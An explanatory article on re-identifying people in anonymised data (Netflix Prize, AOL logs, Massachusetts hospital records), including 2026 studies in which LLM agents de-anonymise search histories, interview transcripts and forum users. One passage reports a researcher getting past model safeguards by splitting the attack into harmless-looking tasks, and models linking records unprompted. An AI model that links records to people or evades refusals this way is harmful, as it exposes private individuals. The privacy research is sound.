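# Re-identification in anonymised recommendation datasets

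## What remains in a recommendation dataset after names are removed

A recommender system is software that suggests films, songs, products or posts to a person, usually based on what that person and many others chose before. Building one requires records of real choices, and since the 1990s companies and universities have published such records, including star ratings, listening histories, purchases, clicks and search logs. Before publication they normally delete names and contact details and call the result anonymous. Re-identification means linking a nameless record to the person it describes.

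One of the most popular of these datasets comes from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota. The October 2023 release contains about 32 million ratings of 87,585 films by 200,948 people. Each line records one rating in four fields: a user number, a film number, the rating and the time. "Each user is represented by an id, and no other information is provided," the group writes in the accompanying notes.

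Here is an invented example in much the same format, first as a company's own database might hold it:

| Name | Film | Rating | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | Toy Story | 4 | 3 March 2005 |
| Ana Ruiz | Spirited Away | 5 | 3 March 2005 |
| Ana Ruiz | The Station Agent | 5 | 19 March 2005 |
| Ben Hale | Toy Story | 4 | 8 March 2005 |
| Ben Hale | Spirited Away | 5 | 21 March 2005 |

And then as the public would get it:

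| User | Film | Rating | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7041 | Toy Story | 4 | 3 March 2005 |
| 7041 | Spirited Away | 5 | 3 March 2005 |
| 7041 | The Station Agent | 5 | 19 March 2005 |
| 2263 | Toy Story | 4 | 8 March 2005 |
| 2263 | Spirited Away | 5 | 21 March 2005 |

Names, postal addresses and e-mail addresses are direct identifiers, fields that can each be used by themselves to identify or contact a person. The number 7041 is a pseudonymous ID, an arbitrary value that doesn't identify Ana by itself but still links all her rows.

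Deleting the user number as well would leave five unconnected ratings. Anyone could still average the ratings for Toy Story, but nobody could tell that a person who liked it also liked Spirited Away, and recommenders depend on that kind of information. Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) criticise an older dataset for this in *Yambda-5B*, their paper on a release of 4.79 billion listens, likes and dislikes from the streaming service Yandex.Music. The advertising company Criteo published a terabyte of click logs without user or item identifiers, so the logs are of little use for studying how one person's choices follow on from each other.

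The standard technique is collaborative filtering, which recommends items to one person based on patterns in many people's behaviour. In the example, users 7041 and 2263 agree on two films, so 2263 might get The Station Agent as a suggestion. Matrix factorisation does this at scale. It treats the ratings as a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each film, and gives each person and film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For example, a person with (1.2, 0.3) and a film with (3, 1) give 1.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.9 stars. Training adjusts the lists until the predictions are close to the ratings already in the grid, with a penalty on large numbers to avoid fitting those ratings too closely. A person's list can only be learned from that person's ratings, so the dataset has to show which ratings belong to the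 same person.

Hashing user identifiers hides the account numbers but leaves each person's rows linked, because a hash is a one-way scramble that always turns the same input into the same output. *Cross-Scenario Unified Modeling of User Interests at Billion Scale* (2025) describes a dataset from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu and says that its user identifiers are hashed "to prevent any possibility of re-identification". In the paper's sample record, a person's rows show how many seconds they spent on a post, whether they saved it or read the comments, and when. The publishers also left out device and location data and shifted the timestamps "consistently". If that means one shift for everybody, the gaps between a person's actions stay the same.

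### Sparse data and the long tail

Recommendation datasets are sparse. Each person has interacted with few of the many items, so hardly any two records are alike. The 2023 MovieLens release covers 200,948 people and 87,585 films, which makes 17.6 billion possible person-film pairs, and ratings exist for about 0.18% of them. The average person rated 159 films.

In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) measured how similar subscribers' records were in the Netflix Prize data, a set of ratings from 480,189 subscribers that the film rental company released for a contest in 2006. They scored the overlap between two subscribers as the number of films both had rated, divided by the number that at least one of them had rated. Most subscribers had no score above 0.5 with anyone else in the dataset. The score ignored stars and dates, and counting those would have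 made the records look even less alike.

Part of the reason is the long tail. A few titles are very popular, and thousands of others are rarely chosen. In the Yandex data, many tracks have only one or two interactions from a million users. Nearly everyone's history includes something unusual. In the Netflix data, 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the 500 most rated.

### The Massachusetts hospital records

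To identify user 7041, an attacker needs auxiliary data, meaning anything they already know or can find out about a person from outside the released dataset. Matching auxiliary data to a released record is called a linkage attack, and the most famous example did not involve films.

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, gave researchers a file on about 135,000 employees and family members and sold a copy to industry. The file had no names but nearly a hundred other fields for each medical encounter. Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge, where the state's governor lived, for twenty dollars. Both files included ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six voters on the list shared the governor's birth date and three of them were men. Of those three,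 only the governor lived in his ZIP code.

None of the three fields identifies anyone alone. Each is a quasi-identifier, an attribute that identifies someone only in combination with others, though Sweeney uses the word for the whole combination. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census counts to estimate that ZIP code, sex and full birth date probably single out 87% of Americans. With county in place of ZIP code, the share fell to 18%. Uniqueness is common when possible combinations far outnumber people. In Cambridge, 365 days, 100 birth years, two sexes and five ZIP codes allow 365,000 combinations for only 54,805 voters. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle) redid the ZIP code calculation on the 2000 census and got 63%.

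In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones criticises the Massachusetts case, pointing out that the voter list covered only about 55% of the people living in Cambridge. A man who had never registered could have shared the governor's birth date and ZIP code without appearing on the list. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, and the chance that none of the other 173 had the governor's birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62%. Barth-Jones tries other plausible head counts and never gets much above 66%. He attributes the certainty of the match to news coverage of the governor's collapse in public, which reported the hospital, the dates and the tests.

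That seems right about the governor, but the argument is weaker for everybody else, because in a later test the names were checked. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) summarises the test, in which Sweeney's team looked at 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, whose participants publish their DNA and health details. Of these, 579 had given ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the team put names to 241 of them using voter rolls and other public records. The project then checked the names, and *How unique am I?*, from Sweeney's own group, the Data Privacy Lab, gives the accuracy as 84 to 97%, where the higher figure accepts nicknames and variant first names. Because the register was incomplete, the team missed more than half of the possible matches, but the matches they did make were mostly correct, and these people had not been in the news.

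Barth-Jones's argument is stronger for data that publishers have coarsened. Since 2003, a standard route to releasing US health records has limited birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to at most the first three digits. When a government team tried to re-identify people in about 15,000 records prepared this way, it correctly matched two. In *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, the Future of Privacy Forum draws a similar lesson from the genome test, which it does not consider an indictment of de-identification itself.

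Sweeney's remedy, k-anonymity, formalises the coarsening by requiring each record to match at least k−1 others on the attributes an attacker might know. Her example, with k = 2, cuts birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to four digits, so that two rows share the values Black, 1965, male, 0214*. One lists "short breath" as the medical problem and the other "chest pain", and an attacker can't use a voter list to tell them apart. The method assumes, as Sweeney states, that the publisher can tell in advance which attributes also appear in outside sources. That is at least arguable for a hospital file, but it fails for ratings, since any film might be the one a colleague remembers.

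Linking records does not require demographic fields. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney says that any unique combination that appears in both a named and a nameless dataset is enough to link them. A few films can be such a combination, and the number needed can be calculated.

### Counting in bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among N takes log₂ N bits, so finding one of the 480,189 Netflix subscribers takes about 19 bits. A fact that is true of a share s of the people supplies log₂(1/s) bits. Knowing that someone rated a film therefore supplies 1 bit if half of the subscribers rated it, about 6.6 bits if 1% did, and about 13 bits if only fifty did.

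Knowing that someone has rated three films, each rated by 1% of the people in the dataset, gives 19.9 bits of information, slightly more than the 19 needed to single out one person. The first film narrows 480,189 people to 4,802, the second to 48, and the third to an expected 0.5, so someone who has rated all three is more likely than not the only person who has.

This calculation wrongly treats the three choices as independent. People who seek out one Hungarian art film tend to seek out others. In an invented example, if 10% of the first film's audience had also rated the second, and 20% of those had rated the third, 96 people would remain and the three films would together provide 12.3 bits. Narayanan and Shmatikov likewise warn that, because audiences overlap, the gain from one film in their figures can't be multiplied by the number of films. Dependence can also help the attacker, because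 two films whose audiences rarely overlap narrow the field more than the simple sum suggests.

The estimate is still a useful guide, mainly because a little more information makes up for its errors. The 96 people left over in the invented case amount to 6.6 missing bits, which one more 1% film from an unrelated part of the catalogue would supply. Dates also help. If the 4,802 people who rated a film had done so evenly over the six years of the Netflix data, knowing the right fortnight would leave about 31 of them. Real ratings bunch up, so this overstates the gain. A larger dataset gives little extra protection, since doubling the population adds only one bit. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back at their earlier work, note that 33 bits are enough to pick one person out of the whole world, which is only 14 more than Netflix required.

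Census data can be used to check the same shortcut. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* assumes independence several times and arrives at 29.7 bits for ZIP code, sex and birth date together. Singling out one person in the US population takes a little over 28 bits, so by this estimate everyone should be unique, but Sweeney found that 87% were and Golle found 63%. The shortcut overestimates how many people an attacker could identify, but it gets the scale right. It does so for film ratings too, since Narayanan and Shmatikov needed a handful of them in the real Netflix data.

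Barth-Jones's objection also applies to ratings, at least in principle. Netflix published the records of roughly one subscriber in eight, so a record that fits a person might belong to someone else if that person's own record was not published. The risk depends on how many people share the same combination of details. The governor's ZIP code had 174 men of his age and only 365 possible birthdays, so another man could well have shared his. Thousands of films, each with a rating and a date, allow so many more combinations that a coincidental match is far less likely.

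### Three separate harms

The most obvious harm comes from finding someone's record. An attacker who knows three films Ana rated and uses them to identify her as user 7041 can see every other film she rated, with the dates, because the pseudonymous ID links all her ratings.

Learning that a person is in a dataset can harm them even if the attacker never finds their row. Being in a film-ratings dataset may reveal only that they had a subscription. But everyone in the Massachusetts file was a state employee or a relative of one, and being in a dating site's click log would reveal much more.

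An attacker can also learn a person's trait without identifying their row. In Sweeney's k = 2 table, two rows read Black, 1965, female, 0213*, and both list hypertension as the medical problem. A neighbour who knows that a woman of that description is in the table can't tell which row is hers, but can still learn that she has hypertension. In behavioural data, the trait may not be a column at all. Narayanan and Shmatikov (in the 2019 piece) cite work that inferred pregnancy from shopping records and psychological traits from Facebook likes. Predicting an undisclosed trait from a person's other data is called attribute inference, and it works equally well whether or not the attacker can name the person.

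The formal definitions in their 2008 paper cover all three. Sim(r, r′) is the similarity of two records on a scale from 0 to 1. A dataset counts as de-anonymised if an attacker with some auxiliary data about record r can produce a record r′ such that Pr[Sim(r, r′) ≥ θ] ≥ ω, where θ sets how close the answer must be and ω how often the attack must succeed. A very similar record is enough, even if it isn't the target's own, because it reveals the same traits. If a release covers only some of the customers, the attacker must also be able to detect, with probability at least ω, when the target's record is missing.

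## The AOL search logs: people identified by what they typed

An attacker must already know something about people to identify them from their film ratings. Search queries are more revealing, because people type in their towns, surnames, employers and illnesses. In the summer of 2006 AOL, then a large US internet provider, published about 20 million search queries.

AOL's research group posted the file for academics who study search. According to the accompanying notes, AOL's *500k User Session Collection* (2006), it covered 657,426 users between 1 March and 31 May 2006. Each line gave a user number, the query and the time, plus the rank and domain of the result if the user clicked on one. AOL had swapped account names for numbers, changed the case of the letters and removed most of the punctuation. Otherwise the queries were as people had typed them. Here is an invented extract in roughly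 that format, for Ana Ruiz from the earlier example:

| User | Query | Time | Clicked result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7041 | plumbers in harlow falls | 4 March, 09:12 | 2nd, a trade directory |
| 7041 | ruiz family crest | 11 March, 20:40 | none |
| 7041 | houses sold mill pond estate harlow falls | 2 April, 18:05 | 1st, an estate agent |
| 7041 | lump on dogs neck | 9 May, 23:31 | 4th, a pet health site |

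Ana's account name is gone, but her surname, town and neighbourhood are in the queries, and the number 7041 ties them together.

The file held 21.0 million new queries, about 32 per user, and 10.2 million of them were distinct. Each distinct query therefore occurred about twice on average, whereas the average film in the 2023 MovieLens release has about 365 ratings. Search logs are much sparser than ratings, and nearly every user's history contains a query that nobody else typed.

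The file was online for about ten days, and hardly anyone noticed until bloggers found it on the weekend of 5 August. AOL took it down on the Sunday night, but people had already posted copies, according to MediaPost's *AOL Search Data Released* (2006). The company apologised the next day, calling the release "a screw up". It said it had provided no personally identifiable data with the records, but conceded that queries "can sometimes include such information". Within days, other people had built websites where anyone could search the log by user number or keyword.

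AOL's chief technology officer resigned on 21 August, and an insider told the press that the company had also fired the researcher who released the data and his supervisor. Subscribers brought a class action, which AOL settled in 2013. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to make AOL notify everyone affected and pay for a year of credit monitoring. AOL's spokesman replied that the company had no list of the affected subscribers, according to Fox News' *Civil Liberties Group Files Complaint Over AOL Data Breach*.

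Copies of the AOL log are still online, and researchers still use them. A dataset released in 2025 for training search-ranking systems contains the raw queries and user numbers of 10,000 people in the log.

EFF's *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2006) counted the obvious identifiers in the logs: 10,835 searches by 4,099 users appeared to contain a street address, 8,457 by 3,739 users a phone number, and 175 by 106 users a Social Security number. The address searches came from only 0.6% of users, and some of those addresses may have belonged to other people. AOL could have deleted strings like these fairly easily, but the queries that led reporters to Thelma Arnold would have remained.

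### How reporters found user 4417749

On 9 August 2006 the New York Times reported that user 4417749 was a 62-year-old widow named Arnold who lived in Lilburn, Georgia, and had agreed to appear in the paper. Battelle (2006), in *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher*, quotes the reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, on the clues they used. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in one subdivision of Gwinnett County. The reporters combined these searches with public listings and contacted her. She said "Those are my searches" when they read part of the log to her.

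Zeller told Battelle that finding her had been easy. The whole job, including the interview and photograph, apparently took the paper less than three days, according to MediaPost's *Just An Online Minute... Privacy Concerns Mount After AOL's Gaffe*.

Some invented numbers show how such vague facts can be enough. Singling out one person among 300 million takes about 28 bits. Knowing that the person lives in a town of 12,000 gives 14.6 bits, and knowing a surname shared by one American in 1,000 gives another 10, which leaves 12 people. If one townsperson in 30 lives in the subdivision, the expected number left is 0.4. This calculation treats the clues as independent, but relatives often share both a surname and an address. The clues are more likely to lead to a household than to one person, so the reporters still had to ask who had made the searches.

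The Times also found that Arnold often looked up her friends' medical problems. Someone who identified her from the log and read it as her own medical history would have attributed her friends' illnesses to her. Inferring personal attributes from search queries is generally prone to this error, because people also search on behalf of others.

### Searching without a list of candidates

In the Netflix attack, the attacker starts with some knowledge of a person, scores every record in a fixed set against it, and checks whether the best match clearly beats the runner-up. The Times reporters instead started with a record and looked for the person behind it. They had no list of people to score and, at the start, no auxiliary data. They took a town and a surname from the queries and used those to decide what to look up next.

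k-anonymity, which already fails for ratings, is no easier to apply to a column of free text, where any word might be a clue.

A match is also harder to verify without a list. Barth-Jones's objection about the incomplete voter list applies more strongly to the open web, where a search misses anyone else who fits the clues but has left no public trace.

One possible response is to remove rare words. EU rules will require Google to share search data with rival search engines and AI chatbots, perhaps from early 2027. *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the shared data will leave out searches containing words that fewer than 50 people used. At least 1,000 signed-in users must also share a record's region, device and language. This filter would remove an odd project title or a very rare surname. It would probably remove fewer clues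 like Arnold's, since plenty of people search for landscapers and more than 50 surely search for Lilburn. Her searches identified her because AOL had published them under one number.

### The 2026 rerun with an AI agent

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the AOL exercise with an AI agent, a large language model that can search the web and choose its own next step. They gave the agent only a search history, so it had to collect the auxiliary data itself, whereas in their rerun of the Netflix attack they supplied that data and a pool of 1,000 records.

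They began with histories of more than 200 queries that included some sign of where the user lived. They then had a language model remove every history in which users seemed to identify themselves, for example by searching for their own name or pasting in a CV. They instructed it to reject any history containing a full name that might be the searcher's, unless the user was clearly looking up someone else or a celebrity. This step might have removed Arnold's log, which included searches for several other Arnolds. From the remaining histories, they picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests.

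The agent, built on Google's Gemini, searched professional directories, institutional pages and archived websites. It identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate by hand from public evidence. Some had made searches related to their own business, which also appeared in public registers. Others had mentioned a project or competition with an unusual name, or an institution that revealed little about them until the agent combined it with local or personal details.

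The authors chose the 40 histories for being rich in clues, so ten out of 40 is not a success rate for the whole AOL file. Nobody knows how many of the other histories lead to a person, so the authors report a count of confirmed cases and no percentage. Their paper says that about 1.6 million histories passed the first filter, which can't be right, because AOL released only 657,426. Even if each of the file's 36.4 million lines counted as a query, fewer than 182,000 users could have had the more than 200 queries that the filter required.

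The paper also gives no count of wrong names among the other 30 histories. The evidence for the 10 is weaker than for Arnold, who confirmed the match herself. Copies of the log, some with commentary on particular users, have been online since 2006, so an agent with web access might have found an earlier guess, and the paper doesn't describe a check for that. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Arnold's case was a fluke, since the most obvious identifying details had already been removed from these histories.

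### Interview transcripts

The same kind of attack works on other text that people produce for one purpose and someone else publishes. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released interviews that its software had conducted with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) focuses on the 125 scientists in this group, whom the software had asked to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output.

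A language model first picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that fitted each project, rated its confidence in each match and gave reasons for and against it. Li repeated the search until it produced no new "very high" ratings. Seven transcripts had a match with that rating, and Li accepted six after reading the transcripts and publications herself. In the seventh case the paper was probably still under review. Some of the six matched publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to those authors.

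Li's six out of 24 is 25%, but it is about 5% of the 125 scientists, and both figures are uncertain because she could not ask anyone whether she was right. Two other groups have since attacked the same transcripts. Ko and colleagues also confirmed six, though they can't tell whether these are the same people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried 33 transcripts and judged nine identifications correct and two wrong, while the agent refused or gave no answer on the other 22. The three results are fairly consistent, at 5 to 7% of the scientists, but in each case the researchers judged their own matches.

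Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. The company called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This reply may settle the question of consent, but the interviewer had told the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them, and it is odd to reassure people in this way and then rely on them to anonymise their own answers.

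Richer text doesn't always make people identifiable. Ko and colleagues also gave their agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names, e-mail addresses and file paths masked, and it identified one person. They could confirm the answer because they knew the logs came from a group of at most 12 possible users, and who was in it. Court rulings seem harder still. Lermen and colleagues cite work in which language models often recognised people described on Wikipedia but struggled with anonymised legal decisions.

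### Matching forum accounts to named profiles

Hand-checked cases can't show how often an attack names the wrong person, so Lermen and colleagues also built tests with known answers. They collected users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They then deleted the links and other direct identifiers and tried to match the accounts to the profiles again.

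In one version, a web-searching agent received a summary of each person's forum activity. It correctly identified 226 of 338 findable people (67% recall) and named the wrong person for 25, so its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%.

The larger version started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched a fixed pool of about 89,000 accounts for the one belonging to each person. One model summarised every account, and a second step turned the summaries into lists of numbers so that similar people had similar lists. Another model picked one or none of the 100 accounts with the closest lists, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. Accepting only high-scoring matches gave 45.1% recall at 99% precision. A version of the Netflix attack adapted to employers, cities and programming languages reached 0.1% recall.

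A larger pool of accounts gave people only limited protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 accounts to 55% with 89,000. The study's extrapolation for a million accounts is about 45%.

One of their tests is closer to recommendation data. They took 9,781 people who discussed films in more than one Reddit community, and tried to match each person's posts in the biggest film community to their posts in five smaller ones. Using only titles, estimated ratings, dates and review text, the system reached 2.8% recall at 99% precision. Recall was much higher for people who had mentioned more of the same films in both places. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of people with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

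The researchers acknowledge that somebody who puts their LinkedIn address on a forum profile probably isn't guarding their anonymity, so these recall figures are likely too high for the average pseudonymous user and for people who are trying to hide.

The other reason is that everyone in the main tests had a match in the pool, and most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account at all. If π is the share of targets who do have a match, then

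precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR is recall, FMR is how often the attack gives a wrong answer for a target who has a match, and FPIR is how often it gives any answer for a target who has none. Suppose TPR is 45% and the two error rates are both 0.5%. Precision is then 99% if every target has a match, and 47% if only one in 100 does.

Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later profile. They report that recall stays at 9% or more, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 has a match. That claim is much less secure than their other results. With so few real matches, 90% precision allows a false answer for only about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included about 5,000 such people, and a single false answer among them would have cut precision to roughly 4%, so there must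 have been none at that confidence level. But zero errors in 5,000 tries is compatible with a true error rate as high as six in 10,000, and at that rate nearly all of the names would be wrong.

### Home and work addresses

The most informative test of whether agents name the right person uses location data, which phone apps collect and data brokers sell. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland. They simulated three weeks of phone positions around each volunteer's real home and any workplace, and added made-up leisure stops as noise. The agent received only coordinates and times, and had to work out the addresses and then search public sources for a name.

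The agent named 19 of the 43 volunteers and got 18 right. A manual web search had indicated that only 25 of the 43 were identifiable, so the agent found 72% of those and 42% of the whole group. Volunteers listed in a public residential register were easier to find. Because the volunteers had supplied their names and addresses, every answer could be checked, which nobody has been able to do for the AOL histories.

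This was still a small test. All the traces came from one simulator, and the agent ran once per person and relied on a Swiss federal register to see whether a building held one household or many. Real traces would contain more errors, but also genuine leisure habits that might help an attacker.

### What agents change about cost and skill

Li's attempts cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes per transcript. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for their web-searching agent, and Thees and colleagues paid an average of $2.24 for 17 minutes of unattended work. Ko and colleagues give no cost for the AOL histories, but trying every history in the file at $2 each would cost about $1.3 million. An attacker would be more likely to use a cheap model first to pick out the promising records, as Li did.

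Ko and colleagues argue that linkage attacks used to be held back by the need for expertise, purpose-built algorithms and laborious checking. This fits the Netflix attack, which required a new algorithm, better than the AOL case, in which two newspaper reporters identified a user by reading queries and consulting public listings. For text, models mainly save labour. Lermen and colleagues similarly say that their models use signals a skilled investigator would also recognise, but at much lower cost.

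Some skill is no longer needed. Li got similar results by typing requests into consumer chatbots, and the agent could match technical research projects that a layperson would struggle to understand. Thees and colleagues' system needed more engineering, with seven stages and a round of tuning on separate test traces.

Careful checking by a person still takes a great deal of labour, and the researchers did much of it. An attacker might skip it. Among the Hacker News users, an attacker who did so would have named the wrong person in one case out of ten.

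The companies that run the models could refuse such requests, but Li got past the safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Ko and colleagues tested an instruction telling models not to link records, using invented pairs of tables with exactly one person in common. Without the instruction, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70 to 80% of cases even when the user asked only an ordinary business question, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25%. The instruction cut the average to 7% for Claude and zero for GPT-5.

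When the user asked for a specific person, the instruction cut Claude's success from 98% to 3%, but its score for completing the assigned task also fell, from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5's task score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. An instruction like this can prevent accidental identification by a company's own analysts, but an attacker would leave it out. Thees and colleagues expect that models small enough to run on ordinary hardware could soon handle much of the work without any provider seeing the requests.

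## The Netflix Prize: subscribers identified by a few film ratings

Film ratings contain no towns or surnames, so an attacker has to start with auxiliary data about the target. The Netflix Prize became the best-known case of its kind because two researchers measured how little of this data an attacker needs to identify a subscriber.

On 2 October 2006, eight weeks after AOL took down its search logs, Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. At the time, the company rented out DVDs by post. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films, made by 480,189 subscribers between December 1999 and December 2005. Each record contained a subscriber number, a film, a date and a rating from one to five stars. The average subscriber had rated 209 films, or about 1.2% of the catalogue.

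Netflix said on the contest website that none of this data needed to stay private. It said it had removed all identifying information, published less than a tenth of its complete data, and perturbed that sample, which according to the contest rules meant deleting some ratings, inserting others and changing some dates. Even subscribers who knew all their own ratings and dates "probably couldn't identify them reliably", the company wrote, and since they already knew them, "that really isn't a privacy problem is it?"

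Narayanan and Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the assurances were worthless. "Releasing the data and just removing the names does nothing for privacy," Shmatikov told a reporter, according to Consumerist's *Researches Claim To Reverse Netflix's Anonymization* (2008).

### How the attack scores a record

Their program compares the auxiliary data on one person with every record in the file. Each film the attacker knows about adds points to a record that contains it, with more points for a rare film and fewer if the stars or the date are off. The score of a record r′ is

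Score(r′) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (e^(−|ρᵢ − ρ′ᵢ| / 1.5) + e^(−|dᵢ − d′ᵢ| / 30)), where wᵢ = 1 / log(nᵢ)

The sum runs over the films in the auxiliary data. Here nᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated film i, ρᵢ and dᵢ are the stars and date the attacker believes are right, and ρ′ᵢ and d′ᵢ are those in the record. A film missing from the record adds nothing to the sum.

Before weighting, an exact rating earns 1 point and a one-star error earns 0.51. An exact date also earns 1 point, a date 14 days off earns 0.63, and a date 30 days off earns 0.37. Because the points are added together, a film the attacker gets completely wrong leaves the true record with a lower score but doesn't rule it out.

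Both the preprint and the published paper omit the minus signs and absolute values from the formula, which must be a slip. As printed, the formula would give a record e² = 7.4 points for a two-star rating of a film that the attacker remembers as five stars, but only 1 point for the correct rating. A rating dated a year too early would get about 190,000 points. Datta, Sharma and Sinha (2012), in *Provable De-anonymization of Large Datasets with Sparse Dimensions*, analysed a close variant that uses the absolute difference between the two values, which fits the corrected version.

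The weight wᵢ mildly favours rare films. With natural logarithms, a film with 50 raters gets a weight of 0.26, about three times the 0.08 given to one with 200,000 raters. Measured in bits, however, the rarer film is about ten times as informative (13.2 bits against 1.3). The weighting is therefore a rule of thumb, and the researchers also chose the constants 1.5 and 30 because they gave the best results in their experiments. This tuning is realistic because, as Narayanan and Shmatikov point out, a real attacker would do the same. Anyone with the file can take a few ratings from a record, try to find the record again, and adjust the constants until it works.

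After scoring all the records, the program subtracts the second-highest score from the highest and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. The researchers call the result the eccentricity. If it is below 1.5, the program reports no match. A higher threshold would produce fewer wrong matches but miss more correct ones.

### A worked example with three records

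Suppose a colleague of Ana Ruiz, the invented subscriber from the earlier example, remembers her talking about three films, but has one rating wrong by a star and all the dates slightly off. The numbers of raters are also invented.

| | Toy Story | Spirited Away | The Station Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 150,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.145 |
| What the colleague remembers | 4 stars, 1 March | 4 stars, 10 March | 5 stars, 15 March |
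| User 7041 | 4 stars, 3 March | 5 stars, 3 March | 5 stars, 19 March |
| User 2263 | 4 stars, 8 March | 5 stars, 21 March | no rating |
| User 5518 | no rating | 4 stars, 9 April | 2 stars, 14 May |

For user 7041 and Spirited Away, the rating is off by one star and the date by seven days, so the film adds 0.097 × (0.51 + 0.79) = 0.127. The other entries work the same way.

| User | Toy Story | Spirited Away | The Station Agent | Total |
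|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7041 | 0.162 | 0.127 | 0.271 | 0.560 |
| 2263 | 0.150 | 0.117 | 0 | 0.267 |
| 5518 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.039 | 0.172 |

User 7041 leads by 0.293. The standard deviation of the three totals is 0.165, so the eccentricity is 1.8 and the program correctly accepts the match.

If Ana had never mentioned The Station Agent, the totals would be 0.289, 0.267 and 0.133. The lead would shrink to 0.3 standard deviations, and the program would report no match. The colleague's memory isn't good enough to distinguish user 7041 from user 2263, since both liked two popular films in the same month.

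The program can also produce a shortlist instead of a single answer by giving each record a probability proportional to e^(score/σ), where σ is the standard deviation. With all three films, user 7041 gets 79%, user 2263 gets 13% and user 5518 gets 8%. An attacker could then use another fact to choose among them, such as roughly when Ana joined Netflix.

Three records are too few to show how clear a match can be, because the winning score inflates the standard deviation. In the real file, hundreds of thousands of records score close to zero, so the standard deviation is small and a true match can be many standard deviations ahead.

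### How much knowledge is enough in theory

Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a theorem about how much auxiliary data always suffices, whatever the dataset looks like. Let N be the number of records, and suppose that the attacker knows m randomly chosen entries of the target's record, each with a similarity of at least 1 − ε to the true value. If

m ≥ (log N − log ε) / −log(1 − δ)

then with probability at least 1 − ε the attacker can find a record whose overall similarity to the target's is at least 1 − ε − δ.

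For the Netflix file, N is 480,189. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the numerator is 13.08 + 3.00 = 16.08 and the denominator is 0.693, which gives 23.2. An attacker who knows 24 ratings has at least a 95% chance of finding a record with a similarity of 0.45 or more. Most subscribers had nobody approximately that similar to them, so the record found would usually be the target's own.

The proof works by elimination. A false match is a record less similar to the target's than the theorem promises. With δ = 0.5, a false match agrees with the target on fewer than half of the target's entries, so each randomly chosen entry has less than an even chance of fitting it. The chance that it fits all 24 is below 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. Even if all 480,189 records were false matches, the chance that any of them fit all 24 entries would be under 3%. With 23 ratings, that chance could be as high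 as 5.7%, slightly above the theorem's limit.

Real attacks need far fewer than 24 ratings because the theorem covers a worst case that rarely occurs, in which every wrong record agrees with the target on almost half of its entries. In the Netflix file, the average subscriber has rated only 1.2% of the films, and a wrong record must also have about the right stars and date to match. If each wrong record had a 1 in 10 chance of matching each known rating, ruling out the wrong records with the same confidence would take seven ratings, or four if the chance were 1 in 100. These figures treat the ratings as independent, which they aren't, but they show that most of the 24 come from the worst-case assumption.

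As Datta and colleagues noticed, this theorem does not cover the program used in the attack. It covers a simpler one that scores a record by its worst-fitting entry, so one completely wrong film would eliminate the true record. Narayanan and Shmatikov used a weighted version on the Netflix data but proved nothing about it.

Datta and colleagues gave a condition that guarantees, for their own variant, that the top-scoring record is the target's. Let M be the average weight of the known films, and let γ be the largest error in any known value, as a fraction of the scale. No record can score more than M, and the target's own record must score at least (1 − γ)M. If the top record leads the runner-up by more than γM, every other record must score below (1 − γ)M, so the top record must be the target's. This condition held for 90% of Netflix records when the error was below 10%.

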